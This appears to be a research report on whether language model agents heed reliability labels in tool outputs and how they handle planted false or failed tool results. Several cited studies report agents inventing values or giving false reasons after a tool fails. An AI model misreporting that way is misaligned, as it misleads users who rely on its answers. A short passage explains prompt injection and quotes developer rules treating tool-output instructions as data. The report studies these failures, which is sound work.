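# Do language model agents respect epistemic status labels in tool outputs?

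## What is an epistemic status label, and what would respecting one require?

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue text. In this report, an agent is a language model that works on a task in several steps and can call tools. A tool is another program, such as a search engine, a calculator, a database, an interpreter that runs code, or a second language model. To call a tool, the agent writes a request. The software around the model, called the harness, runs the request and adds the result, called the tool output, to the text that the model reads next.

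The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's public description of how its models should behave, presents this loop as a series of messages. One message lists the available tools, what each does, and the syntax for calling it. The model calls a tool by writing a message addressed to it. The tool's response goes into the conversation as a new message with the role "tool", and the model runs again. This repeats until the model writes a message that ends its turn.

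An epistemic status label is any mark on a tool output that indicates how far the agent can rely on that output ("epistemic" means "to do with knowledge"). Suppose a shop manager asks an agent on 3 December whether the shop can ship 200 desk lamps. The agent writes `get_stock(item="desk lamp")`, and the harness queries the inventory database and returns `{"quantity": 240, "as_of": "2026-11-12", "sites_reporting": "3 of 5"}`. The number 240 is the content of the output. The other two fields are epistemic status labels, which indicate that the count is three weeks old and leaves out two of the five warehouses.

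Without the two fields, the agent would see only a quantity of 240. If the lamps have since sold out, that output is a silent error, which is a wrong or incomplete tool output that carries no sign of failure. The agent can catch a silent error only by using its background knowledge and whatever else it can look up. A label gives it more evidence, provided that it uses the label.

### Kinds of label

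Labels differ in what they describe and in how much the agent has to add before they are useful. The table applies eight common kinds of label to the lamp query.

| Kind of label | Possible form on the stock query | What the agent must add |
|---|---|---|
| Error flag | "error: connection timed out" | Whether a retry or another tool might work |
| Partial-result notice | "3 of 5 sites reporting" | A guess at what the missing part holds |
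| Confidence score | "confidence: 0.7" | Whether such scores match the facts |
| Reliability grade | "reliability: low" | What "low" amounts to as a probability |
| Source | "count from supplier's website" | How good that source is on this subject |
| Date | "as of 12 November" | How fast the fact changes |
| Verification status | "not yet checked by staff" | How often unchecked counts turn out wrong |
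| Statement that the output is advice | "estimate, for planning only" | Other evidence to set beside it |

A confidence score is only as good as its calibration, even though it looks like the most precise of these labels. Scores of 0.7 are well calibrated if about seven in ten of the statements that carry them are true. A date gives no confidence level, but it may be more useful to an agent that knows how quickly lamps sell.

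The last row distinguishes authoritative outputs from advisory ones. An agent may treat an authoritative output as settled for the task. One example is a record from the system that defines the fact: if the booking system lists seat 14C as taken, it is taken. An advisory output is a hint or an estimate, which the agent should weigh against other evidence. A sales forecast is advisory however good the forecasting model is. Some labels are in a dedicated field of the tool output and others are a few words in the middle of a long text, which affects how easily an agent finds them.

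### Four steps that can fail separately

Respect for a label takes four steps: the agent has to notice it, weigh it, act on it and pass it on.

Noticing the label is the least demanding part, though it may be one word in a tool output of thousands. Weighing it means adjusting how strongly to believe the claim. A three-week-old stock count is good evidence in a shop that sells five lamps a month and nearly worthless in one that sells fifty a day. Acting on the label depends on the stakes as well as on the belief. The agent can query the database again, try another tool, ask the manager, decline to answer, or go ahead because a mistake would do little harm. Passing the label on helps whoever reads the agent's answer. "We have 240 lamps" and "three of our five warehouses held 240 lamps on 12 November" report the same output, but only the second lets the manager judge how far to rely on it. This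 last property is called label propagation, meaning that a label stays attached to its claim after the agent summarises, stores or reports it. If a claim is wrong and has lost its label, the next reader faces a silent error, even though the original tool output included a warning.

An agent can complete the early steps and fail the later ones, for example by noticing a problem but leaving it out of its answer. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) describes a controlled experiment in which agents received corrupted results from web search, code execution and a second model to which they had delegated work. The agents sometimes questioned a result in their reasoning but then gave it to the user without a warning. The experiment does not directly test label use, because the agents' doubts need not have come from a label.

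An agent that adds "figures may be out of date" to every answer will pass on a warning in the right cases without having weighed the label. Measuring its label sensitivity, the change in its behaviour when the label changes and the content stays the same, would reveal this, because the result would be zero. Two simpler measures are the adoption rate, which is how often a false value placed in a tool output appears in the agent's final answer, and the override rate, which is the adoption rate on questions that the model answers correctly without the tool.

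### How far a label should move a belief

Probability theory supplies a standard for the second step, weighing. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. Before calling a tool, the agent assigns probability 0.8 to A and 0.2 to B. The tool gives the right answer with probability *r*, whichever answer is true, and it returns B.

This can come about in two ways. Either B is true and the tool is right, which has probability 0.2 × *r*, or A is true and the tool is wrong, which has probability 0.8 × (1 − *r*). By Bayes' rule, the new belief in B is the first of these as a share of both:

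belief in B = 0.2*r* / (0.2*r* + 0.8(1 − *r*))

If a label gives *r* as 0.95, the agent's belief in B should rise from 0.20 to 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.04), or about 0.83, and the agent should change its answer. If *r* is 0.5, the belief should stay at 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.40), or 0.20, because a tool that is right half the time provides no evidence about which of two answers is correct. If *r* is 0.1, the belief should fall to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.72), or about 0.03, because the tool is usually wrong, so its return of B is evidence for A.

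The break-even point is *r* = 0.8, the same as the agent's initial confidence in A. In this two-answer setting, an agent should switch only if the tool's reliability exceeds the agent's initial confidence in its own answer. An agent that started at 0.99 would be right to keep its answer against a tool with 95 per cent accuracy. If *r* is 0.75, the agent's belief in B should rise from 0.20 to about 0.43, but A is still the best answer, so the final answer alone would not distinguish an agent that weighed the return correctly from one that ignored it.

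How much a tool's reliability should affect an agent's belief depends on the number of possible answers. Suppose there are eleven rather than two, the agent gives A a probability of 0.8 and each of the others 0.02, and the tool, when wrong, picks evenly among the ten wrong answers. If a tool that is right half the time returns B, the agent should raise its belief in B from 0.02 to about 0.17, because a tool that guessed at random would seldom have returned B. A label of "fifty per cent reliable" is therefore not a reason by itself to discard a result.

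### Labels can be wrong too

An epistemic status label is evidence about the quality of other evidence, and labels vary in reliability, so respecting them should not mean obeying every one. A web page can carry the word "verified" because its owner typed it there, and a confidence score can come from an overconfident model. Overly cautious labels can also do harm. For example, a payment may go through even though the confirmation times out, and an agent that trusts the error flag and tries again will pay twice.

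The same arithmetic applies when the agent doubts the label. Suppose the label gives the tool's accuracy as 0.95, but the agent thinks the label is correct with a probability of only 0.6 and that otherwise the tool is right half the time. The agent should use the weighted average, 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77, as the tool's accuracy. The formula then gives a belief in B of about 0.46, so the agent should keep answer A. If it trusts the label with probability 0.9, the accuracy becomes 0.905 and the belief in B about 0.70, so it should switch. Who attached the label therefore matters, and a date that the harness stamps on a return deserves more trust than a date in the text of an unknown web page.

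Agents do not need to do these calculations, and the inputs are rarely known so exactly. But the calculations give the direction and rough size of a sensible response, and an agent can respond too little or too much.

### Good evidence has no right to give orders

"Authority" can mean being a reliable source of facts or being entitled to give instructions. The inventory database may be the definitive source on how many lamps there are. But if a note in the same record reads "reorder 1,000 at once", that note does not authorize the agent to reorder, because the manager asked only about shipping. A user is entitled to direct the agent but may be wrong about the stock. In prompt injection, attackers exploit confusion between the two kinds of authority by planting commands in web pages or emails that an agent will read.

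The two developers with the most detailed published norms agree on how a model should treat instructions in tool outputs. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, quotes the rule from the May 2024 first edition that the model must treat such instructions "as information rather than instructions". By October 2025, OpenAI had defined five levels of authority, with the company's own fixed rules at the top, and had placed tool messages below all five, under the heading "No Authority". Under this scheme, an instruction in a tool output has no authority unless a higher-level instruction delegates authority to it.

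Anthropic has a corresponding rule for its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) distinguishes Claude's "principals" (Anthropic, the businesses that build on the model, and users) from everything else in a conversation, including "conversational inputs" such as tool results, documents and search results. If such an input contains instructions, Claude should take that into account but not treat them as commands. The same applies to what Claude receives from subagents, which are other copies of Claude that it has given part of the work.

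This rule needs some care with labels, because many warnings are phrased as orders, such as "Do not use this figure for billing." An agent that discarded every imperative in a tool output would discard these warnings along with the attacks. If the agent instead treats the billing warning as information, it has reason to think the figure is unfit for billing, even though it has no obligation to obey.

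### What the developers ask about evidence

Askell and colleagues ask for "good judgment" about how much to trust a tool and give two examples. Claude might reasonably trust a well-established programming tool "unless there's clear evidence it is faulty", and should be suitably sceptical of content from low-quality or unreliable websites. In the worked example, this would mean starting with a high *r* for the first and a low *r* for the second, based on the source alone. An error flag would presumably count as clear evidence of a fault. An old date or a middling confidence score is harder to classify, and the passage mentions neither. This omission is consistent with Anthropic's stated preference for models that apply broad principles in new situations rather than follow specific rules mechanically. Anthropic also leaves room for supplementary guidelines on particular matters, including tool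 integrations.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company made the change because models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not explicitly address. The revision keeps the chain of command, which OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as a framework for deciding which instructions apply. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged", so tool messages very probably still have no authority to give instructions.

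The Model Spec's new material on evidence is in a section titled "Consider context carefully". It applies to memories of past conversations, retrieved information, files and the outputs of external tools, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026). Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, quotes its central sentence, that the model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". The model should instead weigh how useful a piece of context is against the risk that it is stale, misread or unsuited to the audience. When something is unclear or sensitive, or a mistake would have serious consequences, the model should disclose its assumption or ask. In one of the Spec's examples, an agent that pays bills automatically should check before paying a bill whose bank details have changed.

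That covers much of weighing and acting. For passing on, the nearest norm is the Spec's value of honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. However, much of the section on context concerns personalisation, such as when to bring up something a user mentioned weeks ago. Applying that section to a reliability grade on a search result is reasonable, but it extends the section's guidance.

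Both companies acknowledge that their models may not behave as their documents describe. Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs "might not always adhere to the constitution's ideals". Cornelißen points out that the October 2026 Spec still includes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

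## How far do agents trust a tool output that carries no label?

When tool outputs carry no label, agents in the experiments so far accept a large share of silent errors, even on questions they can answer correctly by themselves. Labels therefore have room to improve how agents handle these errors.

### False answers planted in three tools

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* reports the broadest measurement, a three-tool experiment on 14 models from six families. For each tool, the experiment started from a correct output and changed only the part relevant to the answer, without adding any sign that something was wrong.

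The search task used 418 questions from FreshQA, a question set that records how quickly each answer changes. Agents wrote their own queries and received up to five web results per search. Before an agent saw the results, another model rewrote them to support a wrong answer that the researchers had chosen. In the plausible version, the wrong answer was a real value that had once been correct or was easy to confuse with the right one. For example, an agent asked to name the German chancellor would read that it was Olaf Scholz, who had left office. One cruder version used the answer to an unrelated question ("11"), and another used an invented name ("Teslan Fengrave").

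In the second task, agents had to summarise three named papers or novels and could delegate the reading to a sub-agent. The sub-agent returned a five-sentence summary of each document without the source text. The researchers either replaced a main claim with a false one or added a false claim to the true ones. One altered summary described the Transformer, the network design behind most language models, as using convolution where the original paper uses attention.

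In the third task, agents solved 300 single-step arithmetic problems by running Python code. The harness multiplied or divided each number in the output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and in half the problems it also reversed the sign. A cruder version used factors of about 2 to 101.

The table gives averages over the 14 models. The override rate covers only items that a model answered correctly in at least two of three attempts without the tool.

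| Tool and false content | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Search: plausible wrong answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Search: invented name or absurd number | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Search: answer to another question | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Sub-agent: main claim replaced | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent: false claim added | 27.3% | 19.9% |
| Code executor: wrong by a factor of up to 2 | 35.5% | 33.5% |
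| Code executor: wrong by a factor of 2 to 101 | 24.5% | 22.7% |

No model resisted false outputs from all three tools. Muse-Glimmer-30B adopted 4.9 per cent of the plausible false results from the code executor, but 67.7 per cent of those from search. GPT-5.4-nano adopted 60.4 per cent of those from the code executor and 83.4 per cent of those from search.

The researchers also ran the plausible search test on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, using 90 of the questions and one run per question. When the false answer reached them, these models adopted it in 48.9 to 59.3 per cent of runs. Their override rates were between 33.3 and 40.0 per cent, lower than the average for the 14 models. The sample is too small to rank the four. For example, the 95 per cent interval for Claude Sonnet 5's override rate runs from 13.6 to 54.5 per cent.

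Agents were no more careful on harder tasks. When they had to look up a fact and then calculate with it, their average accuracy was above 98 per cent with correct outputs and between 19.8 and 26.2 per cent when both tools returned false ones. On multiple-choice questions about long documents, agents that received a false reading report had an override rate of 91.9 per cent. That figure probably overstates how much knowledge the reports displaced. The questions had four options and the models answered only 40.3 per cent correctly without the report, so some of their correct answers must have been lucky guesses.

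All these errors were planted, and several were designed to be believable. Errors that arise in normal use may be less persuasive. *ToolGate* (2026) examined an agent that answers questions about images and found 309 cases in which the agent had the right answer before calling a tool and the tool's output was wrong. The agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 cases (13.9 per cent). However, a model judged which tool outputs were wrong, and two runs of the judge disagreed on 35 per cent of the cases.

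### What makes a false output persuasive

The average for the code executor combines two very different results. Agents adopted the false number in 56.3 per cent of runs when it kept the correct sign, and in 14.7 per cent when the sign was reversed. Adoption was also 13.0 per cent for addition but 57.1 per cent for logarithms, which are much harder to check by eye. Agents therefore do some checking, but they mainly catch errors that are obvious or easy to test.

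Agents seem less likely to check a tool output that states a conclusion. In *Derivation Depth Exposes Reasoning Failures in Tool-Augmented Music Analysis* (2026), models answered questions about pieces of music using an analysis tool. They were nearly perfect when the tool stated the right conclusion. When the researchers reversed that conclusion, accuracy fell to 0 per cent for every model, including frontier models, even when the model could also use the recording. When the tool gave measurements and the models had to draw the conclusion themselves, open models without the recording were only about 35 per cent accurate. The models were much worse at deriving a conclusion than at copying one, which would also make a false conclusion hard for them to catch.

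Agents may also trust some information because it came from a tool. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* tested this by giving six of its models false content as the output of a tool call, as information from the user, or as text under a "Context" heading. For search, the channel made little difference: adoption rates were 75.4 per cent from the tool, 77.4 per cent from the user and 82.7 per cent under the heading. Rates for sub-agent summaries were also similar across the three channels. But agents adopted false calculator values in 40.2 per cent of runs when the code executor returned them, compared with 1.8 per cent when the user supplied them and 3.8 per cent when they appeared as context.

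The search result agrees with work outside tool use. *MisleadQA* (2026) placed false passages directly in the prompts of six models and misled them on 75.4 per cent of the questions that they had answered correctly without a passage. Models therefore tend to rely on false text whether or not it comes from a tool, but their reliance on false arithmetic depends strongly on the setting. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) is consistent with the calculator result. It found that, across eight models, final answers followed an intermediate step much more closely once that step had moved into a tool call.

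The calculator comparison does not show how large the effect of the tool channel alone is. As the researchers note, its conditions differed in access to tools and in the structure of the interaction, as well as in presentation. In the tool condition, the prompt told the agent to solve the problem with the code executor, and the agent wrote the code itself. An agent that has just run a correct program has better grounds for believing the result than one that reads an unexplained number from a user. The comparison does show that the models could usually avoid the false number when shown it, so inability to do the arithmetic cannot explain most of the cases in which they adopted it.

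### Noticing a problem without acting on it

The reasoning that some models produce before answering suggests that agents sometimes notice a false output and adopt it anyway, so a clear label may not solve most of the problem. In code-task runs where the agent had adopted a plausible false value, two Qwen models with full reasoning traces mentioned a conflict in 87.9 and 96.0 per cent of runs, and stated the correct value in 73.0 and 64.2 per cent. In such runs of the search task, they mentioned a conflict about half the time and the correct answer in 17.6 and 28.5 per cent of runs.

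The figures for stating the correct value are more informative, because "conflict" also included remarks about rounding, formatting and failed execution. Two GPT-5.4 models mentioned a conflict in fewer than 15 per cent of adopting runs on either task. But OpenAI and Google provide only summaries of their models' reasoning, which may omit doubts present in the full trace. Two Gemini models appear to mention conflicts in at least 60 per cent of adopting code runs, but those figures are based on three readable summaries for one model and five for the other.

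The traces also come only from runs that ended badly, so they cannot show how often doubt led to a correct answer. Reasoning did help overall. For both sizes of Qwen3 model, the version that reasons at length adopted fewer plausible false values with every tool than the version that answers more directly. For the larger model in the code task, the rate fell from 37.9 to 19.2 per cent. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) found only a modest association between noticing and recovering in agents with faulty tools.

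Even when an agent accepts a false number, the model's internal activations seem to contain much of the information that distinguishes it from a correct one. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, to separate correct code outputs that agents had accepted from false ones that they had adopted. For three models, the probes scored between 0.993 and 1.000, where 0.5 is chance and 1 means that they ranked every false output above every true one.

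A probe can reach such a score using any difference between the two sets, including surface features of altered numbers, and the sets included very large errors. The score therefore doesn't show that the model had information about the error that it could use in its answer. The model's confidence in its output may also fail to reveal the problem. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) measured uncertainty from the probabilities that three models assigned to their words, and found that it stayed low when misleading text turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

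Other work has looked for a more general gap between what models believe and what they do. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, now old, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It estimated each model's confidence in an answer and then gave the model a decision that should depend on that confidence. In one experiment, models bet on future events at given market odds and were told to bet in line with their beliefs. Each model bet on the side favoured by its stated or measured confidence at most 79 per cent of the time, and for the GPT models the figure was often below half. Most of the models had done well at the same task when the event was a fair coin toss, so a failure to understand betting does not explain this.

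A second experiment by Pal and colleagues is closer to tool use. Models answered trivia questions and could call a search tool, but only if they were unsure. The prompt described the tool as reliably correct. A consistent model would search more often as its confidence fell. Most models did so only moderately, and for some combinations of model and confidence measure there was almost no relationship. Well-calibrated models were not much more consistent than others, with an average correlation of 0.17 between calibration and consistency across the experiments. Making an agent's confidence more accurate may therefore do little to improve its decisions.

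Pal and colleagues find two explanations for these results plausible. Models may fail to act on their beliefs, or the researchers' measures may not capture the beliefs that drive action, if a model has a fixed belief at all. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) offers a partial answer by comparing the payoff a model earned in games with what it could have earned by acting on the belief researchers extracted from it. If the model earned less, it failed to use information it had, whether or not the extracted belief is the one that normally drives its moves.

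More recent studies find the same pattern in agents' choices. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, asked seventeen fast models and one reasoning model to choose an agent's next action, and separately asked them factual questions about the same situation. Most wrong actions came from models that had answered the factual questions correctly. Where the facts fully determined the right action, a short program that combined a model's own answers fixed the failure. In one setting of *From Knowing to Acting* (2026), GPT-5.5 with reasoning correctly judged whether it needed a tool but then acted wrongly in 57.3 per cent of cases.

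Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *From Evidence to Action* that much of the failure came instead from agents acting too early or stopping their investigation too soon. They tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on tasks such as issuing a refund after checking that a charge is a duplicate. Claude Opus 5, in its own developer's harness, was right 97.7 per cent of the time when it only had to judge whether a proposed action should go ahead, but succeeded 60.3 per cent of the time when it had to gather the evidence and carry out a single action. Once agents had all the evidence they needed, they usually performed single actions correctly. For tool outputs, this suggests that an agent may notice a problem but do too little to resolve it, which is a different fault from resolving it and ignoring the result.

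### Do larger models defer more or less?

Larger models generally adopted fewer false values in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*. Gemma-4-31B adopted them less often than Gemma-4-12B with all three tools, and GPT-5.4-mini adopted them less often than the smaller GPT-5.4-nano. Exceptions included GPT-OSS-120B, which adopted 58.0 per cent of the plausible false calculations, compared with 54.6 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B.

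Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, report what looks like the opposite trend. Their agents had to assign research papers to one of 40 subjects, using the title and abstract of each paper. They could consult a graph neural network, a model that makes predictions from the links between items, in this case citations. The network returned a predicted subject with a confidence score, so its output was not strictly unlabelled, but the experiment did not vary that score. The researchers measured how often the agent's final answer matched the network's prediction, using Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. (Size here means the number of adjustable values, or parameters, in billions.)

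Agreement averaged 0.60 for the 1.5B model, 0.97 for the 3B model and 0.98 for the 7B model. The 0.5B model, the smallest tested, rarely managed to call the tool. Agents could also request an anomaly score, described in the prompt as higher when the network was more likely to be wrong. In 83 per cent of queries, the 7B agent made exactly one call, took the predicted subject and did not request the score.

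Several differences between the experiments could reconcile these findings, the most important being what they count. Adoption rates count only false values, while agreement also counts cases where the agent was right to follow the network. The 1.5B agent disagreed with the network more often, but its accuracy was 12 to 28 percentage points below the network's. Its lower agreement therefore reflected mistakes, and deferring more often would have made it more accurate.

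The models also differed in how much they knew without the tool. Larger models know more answers to general questions, so they have more reason to keep their own answer when a tool disagrees. In the paper-sorting task, even the 7B model knew little. Without a graph tool, it sorted 16 to 42 per cent of papers correctly, depending on how similar a paper's neighbours in the citation graph were, while the network sorted 30 to 71 per cent correctly.

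The range of model sizes also matters, because almost all the increase in agreement occurred between 1.5B and 3B. Wang and Vemuri tested no model above 7B, which is smaller than any model with a stated size in the three-tool experiment. Their prompt also told agents to gather evidence from tools before answering. The near-total agreement may be peculiar to Qwen. With a matched English prompt, a 7B Qwen model agreed with the network 98 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for Mistral-7B and 60 per cent for OLMo-2-7B.

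Model family also affects how models respond to false text in other settings. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) found that larger Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models followed false statements in their prompts less often, while instruction-tuned Qwen3 models mostly followed them at every size. The type of cue can reverse the trend within one family. *The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) found that larger Qwen3 models resisted a plain outdated note better than the smallest one did, but followed it more when it carried a newer date. These studies give some reason to expect larger models to resist false content that conflicts with what they know, but little reason to expect size alone to produce good judgement about tools.

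### When following the tool is the right policy

A high adoption rate can be consistent with good judgement. Python almost never gets a multiplication wrong, so an agent that always copies its output will almost always be right. The agents in these experiments could not know that the harness had altered the numbers. In the search task, the researchers changed every result that bore on the answer, so a second search would usually support the same falsehood, and agreement among several web pages is ordinarily good evidence.

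Relying on tools also had large benefits. For the six models that researchers tested with correct outputs as well, the tool raised average accuracy from about 53 to 94 per cent on the search questions and from about 86 to nearly 100 per cent on arithmetic.

How reliable must a tool be before an agent is better off with it? Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, provide the numbers for a rough answer. They ran the same agent with faithful search results, with misleading ones, and with none. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the older model Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8, 4.7 and 22.3 respectively. (The score, F1, measures how far the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one, out of 100.) Suppose that the search tool is faithful throughout a task with probability *p* and misleading throughout it otherwise. The agent breaks even when

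44.8*p* + 4.7(1 − *p*) = 22.3

which gives *p* = 0.44. For GPT-4o, whose scores were 65.8, 2.8 and 52.7, the break-even point is 0.79. The stronger model had more to lose from a bad tool, because it could do more without one. In a small test with a calculator, Qwen2.5-7B scored 83 per cent with correct results, 14 per cent with false ones and 52 per cent with none, for a break-even point of 0.55.

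These thresholds apply to agents that must accept the tool's evidence as given. Faults that last for only part of a task do less damage. When Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B a misleading result early in a task and faithful results later, the model scored 39.1, well above its score with no evidence.

The same reasoning weakens Wang and Vemuri's argument that deference reduced accuracy because a capable agent had better options. For papers whose neighbours mostly shared their subject, an agent that could look up the neighbours' subjects was right 81 per cent of the time, while the agent with the neural network was right 71 per cent of the time. But the agent with the network could not look up those subjects. Its main alternative was to rely on the paper's text, which was 42 per cent accurate. Following the network was a sensible general policy for that agent, although it could have used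 the anomaly score to look for exceptions.

Agents can also trust tools too little. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) examined more than 32,000 cases in which models used tools to solve mathematical problems. In 40 to 60 per cent of the cases with wrong answers, the model's reasoning contradicted the tool's result, and in over half of the conflicts the model trusted its own reasoning. A general instruction to be more sceptical could make this worse.

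The override rate for plausible search results was above one half, even though it leaves out most questions on which the agent has no answer of its own. This counters part of the case for deference. Outdated knowledge does not explain the result either, because the override rate was 53.9 per cent on questions whose answers never change. All 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth when they had no tool, but several switched to Albert II after reading the false search results.

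The override rate does not measure how confident the agent was, or should have been, so some of the overrides may have been reasonable. The clearest errors are those that no reasonable trust in the tool could excuse, such as accepting a negative product of two positive numbers. On arithmetic problems that models could solve alone, they adopted on average 15.5 per cent of results that had a plausible size but a reversed sign, and GPT-5.4-nano adopted 44.4 per cent. When the false result had the correct sign, the average was 50.9 per cent. In those cases the right response depends on whether the code executor or the agent's own arithmetic is more reliable, and an unlabelled output gives the agent no information about the executor.

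## Do agents act on a tool's report that it failed or returned only part of the data?

An error flag is the clearest epistemic status label, because a failed call leaves the agent with no result to judge. Agents notice most error flags but are much less reliable at choosing what to do next. They give false answers less often after a flagged failure than after a plausible but incomplete result. There is less evidence on results labeled as partial, because in the main experiments that cut tool outputs short, the agent wasn't told that anything was missing.

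### Errors with and without a message

Early methods for recovering from tool failures mostly assumed that an error would come with a message. In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) studied errors without one. They gave five models arithmetic problems and the output of a broken calculator, which had changed a digit of the correct answer, its size or its sign. Accuracy fell as much as 47 per cent below the models' best score without a tool. The models tended to copy the false result and make up a justification for it.

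Sun and colleagues divided the agent's job into detecting a failure, finding its cause and planning a recovery. They suggested that an explicit error signal could remove the difficulty of all three. Later experiments largely support this for detection, but not for recovery.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* tested agents on reported and silent tool failures separately. Six models worked on 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or managing files, and in most trials the test harness introduced one fault. Three kinds of fault produced an error message: a timeout, a tool that was no longer available, and a renamed parameter. In the fourth kind, the call returned a wrong value in the normal format, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60 per cent, with no error message. The analysis covered 1,694 of the 1,920 trials and left out the rest, in which the agent never made the call that was supposed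 to fail.

A separate model, which did not know whether a trial contained a fault, read the agent's next words and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Agents did so in 91.3 per cent of trials with an error message, 58.8 per cent of trials with a silent error, and 26.8 per cent of fault-free trials in which the call had succeeded.

Without that last figure, the agents would seem to catch well over half of the silent errors. But some of their reports would have occurred anyway. Suppose that agents truly detect a share *d* of silent errors, and report a problem in 26.8 per cent of the remaining trials for unrelated reasons. Then

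*d* + 0.268(1 − *d*) = 0.588

which gives *d* = 0.44. The same calculation for errors with a message gives 0.88. These are rough estimates, but they suggest that agents detected fewer than half of the silent errors and nearly nine in ten of the reported ones.

Detection rates were nearly the same for all three reported faults, between 91.2 and 91.6 per cent, although each fault called for a different response. The agents seem to have reacted more to the presence of an error message than to its meaning.

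This comparison does not measure label sensitivity, because the content changed along with the label. An agent that receives "connection timed out" has no number to copy, unlike one that receives a wrong number, so some of the 32-point gap may come from the missing number rather than from the message.

### Noticing did not ensure recovery

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* counted a trial as a recovery if the files, bookings and other records ended in the same state as in a fault-free run by the same model. Two fault-free runs matched only 63.3 per cent of the time, so that is the baseline for recovery. Only the missing tool clearly reduced recovery, to 39.9 per cent. The rates for the other faults were between 59.2 and 60.4 per cent, within the normal variation between runs.

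Agents recovered in 55.6 per cent of trials when they noticed the problem and in 55.7 per cent when they did not. These overall rates can't show whether noticing helped, because they mix different faults. Silent errors were hard to notice but seldom changed the final records, while a missing tool was easy to notice but hard to work around. Among trials with the same type of fault, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times as high when the agent noticed. After also adjusting for the model, the ratio was about 1.3, and an association of that size could be due to chance.

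The recovery measure also understates the harm from silent errors. If an agent reads a wrong balance and repeats it to the user, the records are still correct but the user has been misled.

Reasoning models recovered from faults about as often as more direct models. The six models formed three pairs, each with a reasoning model and a more direct model from the same family. After a fault, the reasoning models noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Three pairs are too few for a general conclusion about reasoning models, and one of the reasoning models sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so those calls never ran.

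In other experiments, too, agents rejected failed results but did not always find a way around them. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), agents never used an error message as a value in a later call, but reused the false value from a silent error in 42.2 per cent of cases. After an explicit error, however, they could still keep looking for tools that depended on the missing result. In *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer model than those in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, completed 77.0 per cent of tasks when its tools worked. It completed 49.0 per cent when a call failed with a temporary error message and 5.75 per cent when the call returned a temporary silent error.

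### A success flag on an unusable result

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested what an agent tells the user when its only tool fails. They asked an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, for exact values from fictional company systems, such as an account balance. The model had to call a tool, which never returned a usable value. In two conditions, the output included "status: error". In six others, it included "status: ok", but the value was empty, garbled, redacted, out of date, cut off or in the wrong structure.

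Sethi and colleagues' main analysis covered 688 questions. They counted an answer as dishonest if it gave a value that the tool's output could not support, or a false reason for not giving one. With a prompt typical of deployed agents, no answers were dishonest when the tool returned an error status, but between 3.5 and 45.3 per cent were when it returned an "ok" status, depending on what was wrong with the value.

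Dishonest answers were most common for redacted values, though the dishonest category includes answers that only repeat the unusable content, such as saying the balance is "[REDACTED]". That is a poor answer, but it is much less likely to mislead a user than an invented balance.

Server errors and empty results offer the best comparison for judging the label's effect, since neither contains a value. The model answered dishonestly in none of the 86 server-error cases and in about seven of the 86 empty-result cases. This suggests that the status field itself matters, although the two outputs also differed in their wording. It also shows that a false label can do harm, since the model sometimes followed the "ok" on an empty result even though the value was visibly missing.

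The model could usually recognise these failures when it had to report them. When the prompt required it to write a line before each answer stating whether retrieval had succeeded, the overall rate of dishonest answers fell from 14.10 to 0.87 per cent.

### False answers in longer tasks

Agents with several tools and more than one route to an answer were less honest after an explicit error. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents 30 tasks that used real files, databases, a local web server and a command line. The researchers introduced nine types of fault, and every task had another route to the right answer. Across 2,100 runs with a planned fault, the share of correct answers ranged from 18.9 per cent (Llama-3.1-8B) to 67.6 per cent (DeepSeek-V4). Depending on the agent, 5.5 to 25.9 per cent of runs ended with a false or unsupported answer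 stated as fact.

The type of fault explained more of the variation in false answers than the choice of agent did. The table shows the averages for all four agents. The last column includes runs in which the agent reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result.

| Fault | Error shown to agent | Correct | False answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | No | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
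| Malformed data | No | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | Yes | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
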